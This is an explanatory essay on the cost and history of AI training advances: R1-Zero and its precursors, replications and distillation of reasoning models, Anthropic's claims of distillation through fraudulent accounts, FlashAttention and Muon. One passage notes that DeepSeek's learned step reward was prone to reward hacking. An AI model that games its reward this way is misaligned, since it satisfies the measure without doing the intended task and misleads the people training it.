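Epoch AI's earlier estimate of $1 million was more than three times too high. It assumed 65,536 solutions per update, 128 times the true number, but this error was partly offset by its assumption that the chips would run as efficiently as in pretraining. With 5.3 million solutions of 4,000 tokens, its formula gives about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2% of V3's pretraining compute, but R1-Zero took nearly 4% as many chip-hours as that pretraining. The real gap between these percentages is smaller because solutions were longer late in the run, but much of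 the cost probably came from the inefficiency of generating text.

### Nearly three years of precursors

Most of the parts of R1-Zero had been public for years. In March 2022, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues published *STaR*, which had a model with 6 billion parameters write solutions, kept those with the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the process. If the model failed a problem, it got the answer as a hint and had to write reasoning that led to it. Like R1-Zero, STaR used checkable answers and the model's own solutions. But it discarded the wrong solutions, so training never made them less likely, and the small model wrote only short explanations.

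In November 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind used a much larger model to compare feedback on the final answer with feedback on every step, using the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. Both methods produced about the same number of correct answers, but more of those answers rested on faulty steps when the model received feedback only on the final answer. This gave researchers a reason to work on checking steps. The problems were also too easy to show what long reasoning could achieve.

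OpenAI took up step-by-step checking in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues published in May 2023. People labeled 800,000 steps as right or wrong, and the researchers trained a reward model on these labels. With the reward model choosing the best of many solutions to each problem, the system solved 78% of a sample of MATH problems. But the researchers used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

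Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024). They used it to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%, a small gain compared with R1-Zero's. The model had learned from worked solutions before reinforcement learning began, and *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) notes that the rewards came from a trained reward model. Several of the same researchers later built R1-Zero without the worked solutions or the trained reward model, and with a far stronger base model.

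OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and said that the model improved with more training and more time to think. The company didn't publish its training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users, so competitors knew that such a model was possible but not how to build one. R1-Zero doesn't count as an independent discovery of the idea, because DeepSeek knew about o1.

DeepSeek also tried more complicated methods, and in the January version of its paper it described two that had not worked well. The first was to reward individual steps, as in OpenAI's 2023 work. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. Automatic labels were not accurate enough, human labels were too expensive to produce in large numbers, and a learned reward was prone to reward hacking.

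The second was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's Go programs had made famous. The search splits a solution into parts, explores several continuations of each, and uses a value network to estimate which are promising. Text can continue in vastly more ways than a game of Go, so DeepSeek limited the search, and the model then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. The value network was also difficult to train.

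STaR appeared 30 months before o1 and 34 months before R1-Zero. Part of the delay was probably a wait for better base models. But in the published work, researchers were also adding more detailed feedback, while the successful recipe needed less. The $202,000 run looks obvious now only because we know the elaborate methods were unnecessary. This history supports Yudkowsky's view that people can stand to gain a large reward for success and still not know where to search.

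### Why new kinds of training start out cheap

Amodei offers another explanation for the low cost. In January 2025, companies were still spending little on reinforcement learning for reasoning, so raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for a huge gain. A tenfold increase in pretraining would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. He called this a "crossover point", at which several companies could build good reasoning models if they had a strong base model. He expected this to end quickly, because developers were already working to raise spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

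If Byrnes is right, the low cost reflects the timing more than the idea. Hardly anyone had spent much on reinforcement learning, so its easy gains remained despite heavy spending on pretraining. His account also implies a burst of cheap progress after each new method.

Developments in 2025 broadly fit the forecast. OpenAI said o3, released in April, took about ten times as much training compute as o1. In July, xAI presented Grok 4 as using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. DeepSeek's increase was smaller. In December, it put post-training for V3.2 at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, compared with about 5% for R1. These are the companies' own statements, and they don't all measure the same thing. The forecast is harder to check for 2026, partly because Anthropic's accounts don't show this spending separately.

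The early period of fast growth in reinforcement learning compute was bound to be short, because going from 5% of pretraining compute to an equal share takes only a 20-fold increase. After that, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total budget unless it displaces pretraining. Other teams soon showed that reaching R1-Zero's level was still cheap, but staying at the frontier became expensive.

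Amodei considered R1 much less interesting than V3 because it essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* objected that he had passed over R1-Zero, which the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests considered significantly more important than R1. The commenter also asked whether R1-Zero had already been obvious to the large labs. Amodei's argument explains why the training run was cheap, but not why developers had spent years on step labels and learned rewards if a rule that checks the final answer was enough.

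## Copying is cheaper than discovering: replications, distillation and curated data

Within four days of R1's release in January 2025, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, posted a program online that it said would reproduce R1-Zero's behavior for less than $30. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported that the team claimed to have replicated R1 itself. Such stories often confuse three activities: repeating a method already shown to work, training a model on a stronger model's answers, and choosing a small set of excellent training examples. All three can be very cheap, but the advertised price usually leaves out the most expensive part.

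### Repeating a method that works

A laboratory that copies an idea avoids the cost of searching for it. In the earlier example, a laboratory spends $5 million on fifty tests to find one idea that works. A laboratory copying that idea would pay for only one test.

*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the $30 project, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on multiplication and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A program can check the answers to both. The model learned to try different combinations and verify its own attempts, but a 0.5-billion-parameter version did not. At $2 per GPU-hour, $30 buys 15 GPU-hours, or one evening on the two GPUs that the instructions call for. The experiment reproduced this effect, but the model did not come close to R1's range of abilities. The price also excludes Alibaba's work on Qwen and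 DeepSeek's work to discover that such a simple method was enough.

Luo, Tan and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 40,000 competition problems to train DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, raising its score on AIME 2024 from 28.8% to 43.1%. The training took 3,800 A100 GPU-hours, or about $4,500. They estimated that repeating DeepSeek's procedure directly would have taken at least 70,000 GPU-hours even for a model this small, which comes to about $83,000 at the same price.

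They avoided most of that cost by starting from a model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers, and by limiting the length of solutions early in training, when long ones would have wasted computing. According to the model's page, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, the score rose from 22.9% to 33% during the stage with the tightest limit. Raising the limit to 16,000 tokens then brought it to 43%. But the $4,500 paid only for the last step of a much longer process that included DeepSeek's work on the starting model.

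Two other teams started from an ordinary base model, Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek had applied R1-Zero's method to the same model and reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, so the two teams had a fair score to compare their results against.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, reached 48.1% with PPO, the older algorithm that DeepSeek had replaced with GRPO. They chose settings under which the advantage of each token is

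A_t = R − V_t

where R is the reward for the finished solution and V_t is the value network's prediction of that reward just before the token. The more common setting gives more weight to the network's predictions at nearby tokens, and it made training unstable in their tests. They also removed the penalty for drifting from a reference model and the reward for correct formatting, which left only the reward for a right answer.

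Hu and colleagues emphasize that they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps. But each step used 64 solutions to each of 128 problems, so their 1,200 steps used about 9.8 million solutions. If DeepSeek's run on Qwen used as many solutions per step as R1-Zero did, it used about half as many in total. Needing fewer steps is therefore weak evidence that the run cost less. Hu and colleagues don't report what it cost, and the Chinese AI company StepFun supplied the computing.

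A team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong had more trouble. As it reports in *DAPO* (2025), its first attempt with GRPO reached only 30%, and it suspected that DeepSeek had left critical details out of the R1 paper. It closed the gap by adding one change after another:

| Change | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore solutions cut off at the length limit | 36% |
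| Let unlikely tokens become more probable faster | 38% |
| Penalize solutions gradually as they approach the limit | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight, so long solutions count for more | 42% |
| Replace problems on which all attempts succeed or all fail | 50% |

GRPO normally stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by 20% during an update, and the team's second change increased this limit to 28%. Under the 20% limit, a token with a probability of 90% can still become almost certain, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so the model has little chance to develop an unusual approach.

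These two projects show that copying a published method can still take work, even for teams with industrial computing. There was also more than one way to fill in the missing details, since Hu and colleagues matched DeepSeek's score with a simpler procedure. Both teams had succeeded by March 2025, about two months after R1's release.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation can be cheaper still, because the copier doesn't need to repeat the method. In the strict sense, a weaker model (the student) learns from the probabilities that a stronger model (the teacher) assigns to all possible next tokens. People now also use the word for ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's written answers, which requires only customer access to the teacher.

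An early example is *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, March 2023). The team started with 175 questions and answers written by people and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce 52,000 more in the same style, for less than $500. They then trained Meta's LLaMA 7B on these examples for three hours on eight A100 chips, for less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

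The $600 does not include the cost of training LLaMA or text-davinci-003, and Taori and colleagues acknowledge that Alpaca depended directly on both. Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford, said in The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) that the race began as soon as LLaMA came out, and that somebody was going to be the first to fine-tune it on instructions.

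The near tie was also misleading. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 requests with ChatGPT's, and rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

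On standard tests of academic subjects, factual knowledge and programming, however, the imitators did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse, even with more imitation data. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style, but not its knowledge. One imitator explained a technical method in ChatGPT's format but got the explanation completely wrong. Raters without expertise or much time could easily miss such errors, and the five students who judged Alpaca might have missed them too.

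When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 synthetic factual questions similar to those in the test, its accuracy quickly approached ChatGPT's. They also found that using a larger base model improved results much more than adding imitation data did. Imitation was therefore likely to work well with a strong base model and a narrow goal. By 2025, much stronger open models were available, and competition mathematics was a narrow goal that many people cared about.

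In January 2025, NovaSky, another Berkeley team, published *Sky-T1* with the slogan "Train your own O1 preview model within $450". The team collected solutions from Alibaba's open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, discarded the incorrect ones, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite the rest in a consistent format. It then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 examples, which NovaSky says took 19 hours on eight H100 chips.

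The $450 covers those 19 hours but not the cost of creating the examples or running several earlier trials. Training on 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems raised the AIME score from 16.7% to 43.3%, but adding programming examples lowered it to 36.7%, so the team had to find a better mixture. It had also tried smaller models, which improved little and often produced repetitive text.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used even less training. They fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 1,000 solutions from Google's Gemini, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and would cost about $21 at the hourly price NovaSky assumed. They also made the model reason longer with a simple method: when it was about to stop, the program blocked the end marker and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", then checked again after the added word and found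 the third. The method raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, but the benefit leveled off after about six repetitions.

DeepSeek had far more examples. It trained several Qwen models on the 800,000 it had assembled for R1.

| Student, with about 32 billion parameters | Teacher | Training examples | Student's AIME 2024 score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3% | 50.0% |
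| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 79.8% |

Every student scored below its teacher, but the last one scored far above the 47.0% that DeepSeek got by using reinforcement learning directly on a Qwen model of the same size. For a small model, copying R1's answers worked much better than repeating R1-Zero's training.

Some of the comparisons with OpenAI are fragile. Sky-T1's score on AIME 2024 corresponds to 13 correct answers out of 30. NovaSky and Luo and colleagues credit o1-preview with 40.0%, or 12 answers, which puts both of their models ahead, but Muennighoff and colleagues list it at 44.6%, which would put both behind. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, Sky-T1 scored well below o1-preview, at 56.8% against 75.2%.

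Students also lose ability as they get smaller. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the scores of R1 with those of its Qwen students:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
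| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but less than half on the other two tests. A developer who advertised only the MATH result could make a tiny model look almost as good as R1. Still, its 28.9% on AIME was far above the 3.5% that Hu and colleagues got by training an ordinary Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters using reinforcement learning alone. The two starting models may have differed in other ways, but most of DeepScaleR's 43.1% probably came from R1's answers.

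### Choosing a few excellent examples

Muennighoff and colleagues chose their 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,029 questions. They had Gemini solve all of them, then had two Qwen models try the same questions and Claude grade the Qwen models' answers. They dropped any question that either Qwen model had solved and sampled the rest across subjects, favoring questions with long solutions.

The selection of examples mattered. Using 1,000 random examples, or choosing only for length or only for variety, lowered the AIME score by about 30 points on average. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000. Only 53.6% of the chosen solutions were correct, but the model seems to have learned how to work through a problem at length, which it could learn even from flawed solutions. A later version, s1.1, used solutions from R1 instead of Gemini, according to *Test-Time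 Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

Training on only the selected examples saved little money. Using all 59,000 would have cost perhaps $1,200 instead of $21, and the researchers had to generate most of the discarded solutions anyway to make the selection. How little new material the model needed is more interesting than the savings.

Researchers had already seen this with chat assistants. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues made a capable assistant, LIMA, by fine-tuning a large LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers. The examples mainly taught the model a suitable format and style, while its knowledge came from pretraining. That same year, Microsoft began applying careful selection to pretraining data with its phi models. The first, a small programming model, learned from filtered web text and from textbooks and exercises generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Its small training bill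 therefore excluded the cost of building GPT-3.5.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended LIMA's result to hard mathematics. A model fine-tuned on 817 examples scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. Earlier models fine-tuned on about a hundred times as many examples had scored 6.5% and 59.2%. Ye and colleagues argue that a model pretrained on enough mathematics needs only a few good demonstrations of how to use it.

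But the researchers selected those 817 problems from a pool of tens of millions. They first used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to remove the problems it could solve in a few attempts. They then had R1 and other strong reasoning models try the rest repeatedly, and kept only the problems that these models usually failed.

Choosing the 817 examples could easily have taken more compute than training on them, even if the researchers repeated the examples many times. For a rough calculation, suppose the first filter makes four attempts at each of 10 million problems and writes 1,000 tokens per attempt. That takes about 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on one pass through 817 solutions of 5,000 tokens each takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, some 700 times less.

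Reinforcement learning also benefits from selecting training problems, up to a point. *LIMR* (2025) describes a way to measure how much each problem contributes to learning. Training on 1,389 problems selected this way worked as well as training on the full set of 8,523, or better. But Hu and colleagues found that training on the 7,500 problems of MATH soon stopped helping, while a larger and more varied collection kept raising the scores. The two results are compatible if many problems in a single collection are redundant but new kinds of problem are still valuable.

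### How much of a tenfold gap can copying close?

For a company, the important question is whether copying can make up for having fewer chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Epoch considers three ways for poorer developers to compete: inventing better methods, reproducing the leaders' methods, and learning from the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps poorer developers more than richer ones.

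Epoch AI sees no reason to expect invention to favor companies with fewer resources. Scarce chips may push a company to try risky, efficient designs, but rich companies can run more experiments and pay higher salaries.

Other groups can sometimes reproduce the leaders' methods quickly. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, and Epoch AI reports a rumor that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. In biology, a small academic team took seven months to come fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure program, although DeepMind had revealed only the outline of its design. The team may have used about half as much training compute, but its program scored 80.3%, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Rich companies can copy published methods too, so copying doesn't clearly favor groups with less money. MiniMax and Z.ai still use most of their research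 compute for experiments, which suggests that they can't copy everything they need.

Distillation is the most promising route. Epoch AI finds that matching the scores of the Qwen models distilled from R1 by pretraining alone would have taken several times as much compute for GPQA Diamond, and hundreds of times as much or more for MATH. Epoch AI is wary of such large gains on single tests, so it also cites broader evidence. Ai2's Olmo 3 outperformed comparable open models after training on a sixth as many tokens, partly because of distillation. People also preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the smaller model may have had several times fewer parameters.

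From this, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities. For a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute, a threefold saving would shrink the tenfold gap to about 3.3-fold, and a fivefold saving would shrink it to twofold. The evidence is thin, since one example measures tokens and another measures parameters. Rich companies also distill their own models, which reduces the advantage for everyone else.

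Distillation has other limits. Distilled models tend to do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts, and a leading company can keep its best model from the public. Epoch AI also cites Nathan Lambert's view that strong reasoning across many settings usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. A company that relies on distillation can stay close behind the developer of the model it copies, but it needs other methods to get ahead.

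### Anthropic's accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies often went through resellers.

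| Company | Exchanges | Tokens, at 10,000 per exchange | What the company was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy censors |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Coding, use of software tools, control of a computer, images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion | Coding and use of software tools |

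Lambert suggested the figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, and Epoch AI uses it in its own estimate for MiniMax. The 800,000 examples used to train the Qwen models distilled from R1 came to about 4 billion tokens. By that standard, the alleged MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns were very large, and even DeepSeek's would have been big enough to be useful.

Anthropic said DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which would produce chains of thought to train on. Other prompts had Claude score answers against a set of criteria, so that it acted as a reward model. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and signs of the computer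 systems behind the requests, and in some cases with help from other firms that had seen the same behavior.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic did not publish the underlying data. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with all three companies and used the statement to argue for export controls. It argued that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on American models, but the statement doesn't support so broad a conclusion. It gives the number of exchanges without measuring how much they improved any model, and it doesn't show that copying produced designs such as DeepSeek's compressed attention.

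Calling distillation "theft" also makes the legal position sound clearer than it is. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the companies of violating corporate law, but Anthropic's complaint was that they broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic calls distillation a common and legitimate method when a company uses it on its own models. Epoch AI has heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs, but offers no evidence for them.

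Anthropic said it was building better detection, checking certain kinds of account more strictly, sharing information with other companies, and looking for ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. If these measures work, distillation will become more expensive.

### Which of these were discoveries?

TinyZero and Open-Reasoner-Zero came after R1-Zero, so neither marks the end of the discovery lag for reinforcement learning on checkable answers. But they are evidence that DeepSeek's result was real and that others could have obtained it cheaply once they knew what to do. Alpaca and Sky-T1 likewise applied known methods to models that had just become available.

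A few of the projects added something new. DeepScaleR gradually increased the length of its solutions. Together with the distilled starting model, this cut the estimated bill by a factor of 18, but Luo and colleagues did not report how much each contributed. The changes in *DAPO* raised a score from 30% to 50%, but a competing team reached 48.1% without most of them. Adding "Wait" to the model's reasoning helped s1 solve two more of 30 AIME problems. These are worthwhile improvements to a method that somebody else had found, but none has shown a threefold gain in equivalent compute across several kinds of test.

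LIMA and LIMO have a better claim to being cheap, high-impact ideas. They showed that a pretrained model may need only about a thousand good examples to use abilities it already has, which many developers did not expect. The direct saving was small because fine-tuning was already a minor expense. The finding mattered more because it helped explain where a model's abilities come from, and it made research on reasoning affordable for groups that could never have trained the underlying model.

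## FlashAttention and Muon: faster training from small teams

Two widely used methods for faster training came from small teams. Five university researchers published FlashAttention in May 2022, and Keller Jordan and a few collaborators developed Muon in public in late 2024. If heavy industry spending uses up the cheap gains in any area, it should do so in training speed, because faster training is easier to value than better answers. Engineers can time a speedup and calculate the savings from the compute bill, whereas a company has to judge what the better answers from reasoning methods and curated examples are worth.

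### Why standard attention is slow

Besides its key and value, each token has a third list of numbers used in attention, called the query. The program compares a token's query with the key of each token it can attend to, and each comparison gives a score. A function called softmax raises e to each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights that add up to one. The token's result is the weighted average of the values.

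N tokens have N² scores. The standard program writes the scores to the chip's main memory, reads them back to compute the weights, writes the weights, and reads those back to average the values. On Nvidia's A100 chip, main memory holds 40 to 80 GB and transfers 1.5 to 2 trillion bytes per second. The chip also has about 20 MB of memory next to its processors, which is roughly ten times as fast but far too small for the full table of scores.

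Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, measured the effect on GPT-2 medium, with texts of 1,024 tokens, 16 heads and 64 texts at a time. At two bytes per number, the table of scores takes

1,024² × 2 bytes × 16 heads × 64 texts ≈ 2.1 GB

for one layer. The forward and backward passes together moved 40.3 GB, as if this table had made the trip about 19 times. At 1.5 trillion bytes per second, the transfers alone take 27 milliseconds, about two thirds of the 41.7 milliseconds that the whole calculation took.

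Longer texts make this much worse. At 65,536 tokens, the scores for a single text would take 137 GB, more than the chip can hold.

### Tiling and the running softmax

FlashAttention cuts the queries, keys and values into blocks, or tiles, that fit in the fast memory. It computes the scores for one block at a time, uses them immediately and discards them, so it never stores the full table.

Softmax is hard to compute in blocks because it divides by a total over all the scores, which the program can't finish computing until it reaches the last block. Programs also subtract the largest score from every score first, because e raised to a large number can exceed what the chip can represent. That largest score may also be in the last block.

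The running softmax solves both problems. In simplified form, the program keeps three quantities for each query: the largest score so far (m), the total of e^(score − m), and the sum of the values, each multiplied by its exponential. When a later block contains a larger score, the program multiplies the total and the sum by e^(old m − new m) to correct what it has already added up.

Suppose a query has scores of 1, 3, 2 and 5 for tokens with values of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and each block covers two tokens.

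| | m | Total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first block | 3 | e⁻² + 1 = 1.135 | 10e⁻² + 20 = 21.35 |
| After the second block | 5 | 1.135e⁻² + e⁻³ + 1 = 1.203 | 21.35e⁻² + 30e⁻³ + 40 = 44.38 |

The result is 44.38 / 1.203 ≈ 36.9, exactly what the standard method gives.

During the backward pass, FlashAttention recalculates the attention weights from the queries and keys, which is faster than fetching them from main memory. In the GPT-2 test it did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention, but it moved only 4.4 GB and finished in 7.3 milliseconds.

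Dao and colleagues also calculated that, for a long text of N tokens, standard attention moves an amount of data proportional to N², while FlashAttention moves an amount proportional to N²d²/M, where d is the length of a query vector and M is how many numbers fit in the fast memory. With d = 64 and M = 50,000, d²/M is about 0.08, which suggests a twelvefold reduction before constant factors. The measured reduction was ninefold.

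### What it saved

Dao and colleagues trained two sizes of GPT-2 on eight A100s and compared the training times with those of Hugging Face's implementation and Nvidia's Megatron-LM.

| Model | Hugging Face | Megatron-LM | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9.5 days | 4.7 days | 2.7 days |
| GPT-2 medium | 21.0 days | 11.5 days | 6.9 days |

FlashAttention's often-quoted threefold speedup is relative to Hugging Face's program. It was 1.7 times as fast as Megatron-LM, which Nvidia's engineers had already optimized. It beat Nvidia's record-setting program by 15% on BERT-large, an older model, with texts of only 512 tokens. The gain was smallest over the program that specialists had optimized most, as we would expect from Christiano's argument.

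FlashAttention also made it practical to train on longer texts. With it, GPT-2 small trained on 4,096 tokens at a time in 3.6 days. That was less time than Megatron-LM needed to train the same model on 1,024 tokens at a time, and the loss was about 0.04 lower. FlashAttention also produced the first Transformer to do better than chance on Path-X, a test that requires reading 16,384 tokens.

### Four years between the parts and the program

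The running softmax was already four years old. Milakov and Gimelshein (2018), at Nvidia, showed in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* how to find the largest score and the total in a single pass. This cut the memory accesses per number from four to three and made softmax up to 1.3 times as fast. Memory still limited the speed, so they suggested merging softmax with the layer before it, though they called this "more challenging" and had in mind the layer that predicts the next word, not attention.

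In *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n²) Memory* (December 2021), Rabe and Staats calculated attention block by block and handled texts of a million tokens. They aimed to reduce memory use and accepted that recalculating the scores would slow training. Dao and colleagues knew of no earlier method of this kind that saved memory without losing speed.

Researchers had not yet recognized that a program could do more arithmetic and still finish sooner, and they lacked a single program for the chip that kept every intermediate step in fast memory. Writing one took a lot of low-level engineering. Dao and colleagues started from existing Nvidia code and discussed the algorithm with Rabe and Staats.

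Many researchers were trying to speed up attention at the time, mostly with approximations that needed fewer operations. Several of these saved little or no time because their designers counted arithmetic and ignored memory traffic. Database and image-processing engineers had long designed programs around memory traffic. The attention researchers knew that a faster method would be valuable but still focused on the wrong bottleneck, which is the kind of failure Yudkowsky expects.

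Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that the FlashAttention experiments used 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about $9,000 at the price assumed earlier for GPT-3. This excludes any failed trials that Dao and colleagues did not report. A developer who only wanted to test the speed would need far less compute, because the results are mathematically the same as with standard attention and a few training steps are enough. For nine of the 36 innovations that Barnett catalogued in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, the published experiments used negligible computation.

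Faster attention speeds up a very large model less than it does GPT-2 at the same text length, because the larger model spends more of its time on multiplications outside attention. But cutting GPT-3's training time by even a tenth would have saved $400,000 to $500,000 on one run. Judging by what they published, developers therefore missed a worthwhile speedup from 2020 until 2022. The main defense is that few people knew both the mathematics of attention and chip programming well enough to build faster attention.

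### Later versions

Each later version of FlashAttention has adapted to new hardware or removed inefficiencies in the previous version. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) lists FlashAttention-2 (2023), which divided the work better among the chip's processors; FlashAttention-3 (2024), which overlapped more steps and used lower-precision numbers; and FlashAttention-4 (2026).

FlashAttention-4 is for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), these chips doubled the speed of matrix multiplication, but the units that calculate exponentials improved more slowly. Softmax therefore became the bottleneck. FlashAttention-4 approximates exponentials with polynomials and corrects the running totals only when necessary, rather than after every block.

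*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, draft, September 2026) replaces the running maximum with a fixed number in many cases. Across 24 tests, the resulting program was 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average, though slightly slower on one common type of calculation. *AVO* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to write such programs, describes FlashAttention-4 as already highly optimized. So people found the easy improvements within a few years of the first large gain, and new chips have since made some further improvements possible.

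### Muon: evening out the update

FlashAttention makes each training step faster, while Muon makes each step slightly slower but reduces the number of steps needed. Like other optimizers, Muon starts from the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss.

The gradient is noisy, since every batch of text is different, so most optimizers use momentum, a running total of recent gradients:

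M_new = μ × M_old + G

Here G is the latest gradient and μ is a number slightly below one. Changes that consistently point the same way add up, while random ones largely cancel. AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, also divides each parameter's momentum by the typical size of its recent gradients. It treats every parameter separately.

Muon treats each grid of parameters as a whole. The momentum for a grid is also a grid, which is a sum of independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Jordan and his collaborators found that a few directions dominated the real updates they inspected. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal, an operation called orthogonalizing the update. The developers suspect that the weak directions matter for learning, but they have no proof.

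Calculating the directions exactly would take too long. Muon scales the grid so that no strength exceeds one, calls it X, and applies the Newton–Schulz formula five times:

X_new = 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. This formula changes each strength x to 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵ and keeps the directions the same. The table shows what happens to the strengths of one strong direction and one weak one.

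| Step | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The first direction starts 18 times as strong as the second, and they end up nearly equal. Their strengths don't settle at exactly one, but this did no harm in the developers' tests. The formula uses only matrix multiplication, the operation AI chips do fastest.

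In theory, the extra arithmetic is at most 5m/B of the total, where m is the width of the model and B is the number of tokens per update. For Llama 3.1 405B, with m = 16,384 and B = 16 million, that is 0.5%. In practice, the overhead can be much higher because a large model's grids are spread across many chips. *Dion* (2025) estimated that, with the software available in early 2025, repeated work would add 278 days to Llama's training. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, published on the website of FlashAttention's lead author, offers a faster procedure but notes that the overhead still grows quickly with model size.

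### The NanoGPT speed contest

Jordan developed Muon for a contest he runs. Participants train a small GPT model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, and the fastest program holds the record. Anyone can see and reuse the record-holder's code. In October 2024, switching from AdamW to Muon made the record program 1.35 times as fast. Seven researchers set the next twelve records, all with Muon.

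Before Muon, researchers had published many optimizers that supposedly beat AdamW by a wide margin, but almost nobody adopted them. Jordan reasoned, much as Christiano does, that companies spending billions on training wanted to spend less, so the methods they ignored probably didn't work. He attributed the claimed gains to comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. The contest addresses this problem by requiring a new method to beat a program that other people have already tuned as well as they could. AdamW also takes less time per step than Muon, so anyone who could make it learn as much from each token could take the record with it.

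Testing at this scale costs very little. Jordan's group also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to roughly the level of the largest GPT-2. Training took 10 hours on eight H100 chips with Muon and 13.3 hours with AdamW, or about $160 and $213 at $2 per GPU-hour. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) claim that the optimizer uses data over 30% more efficiently overall.

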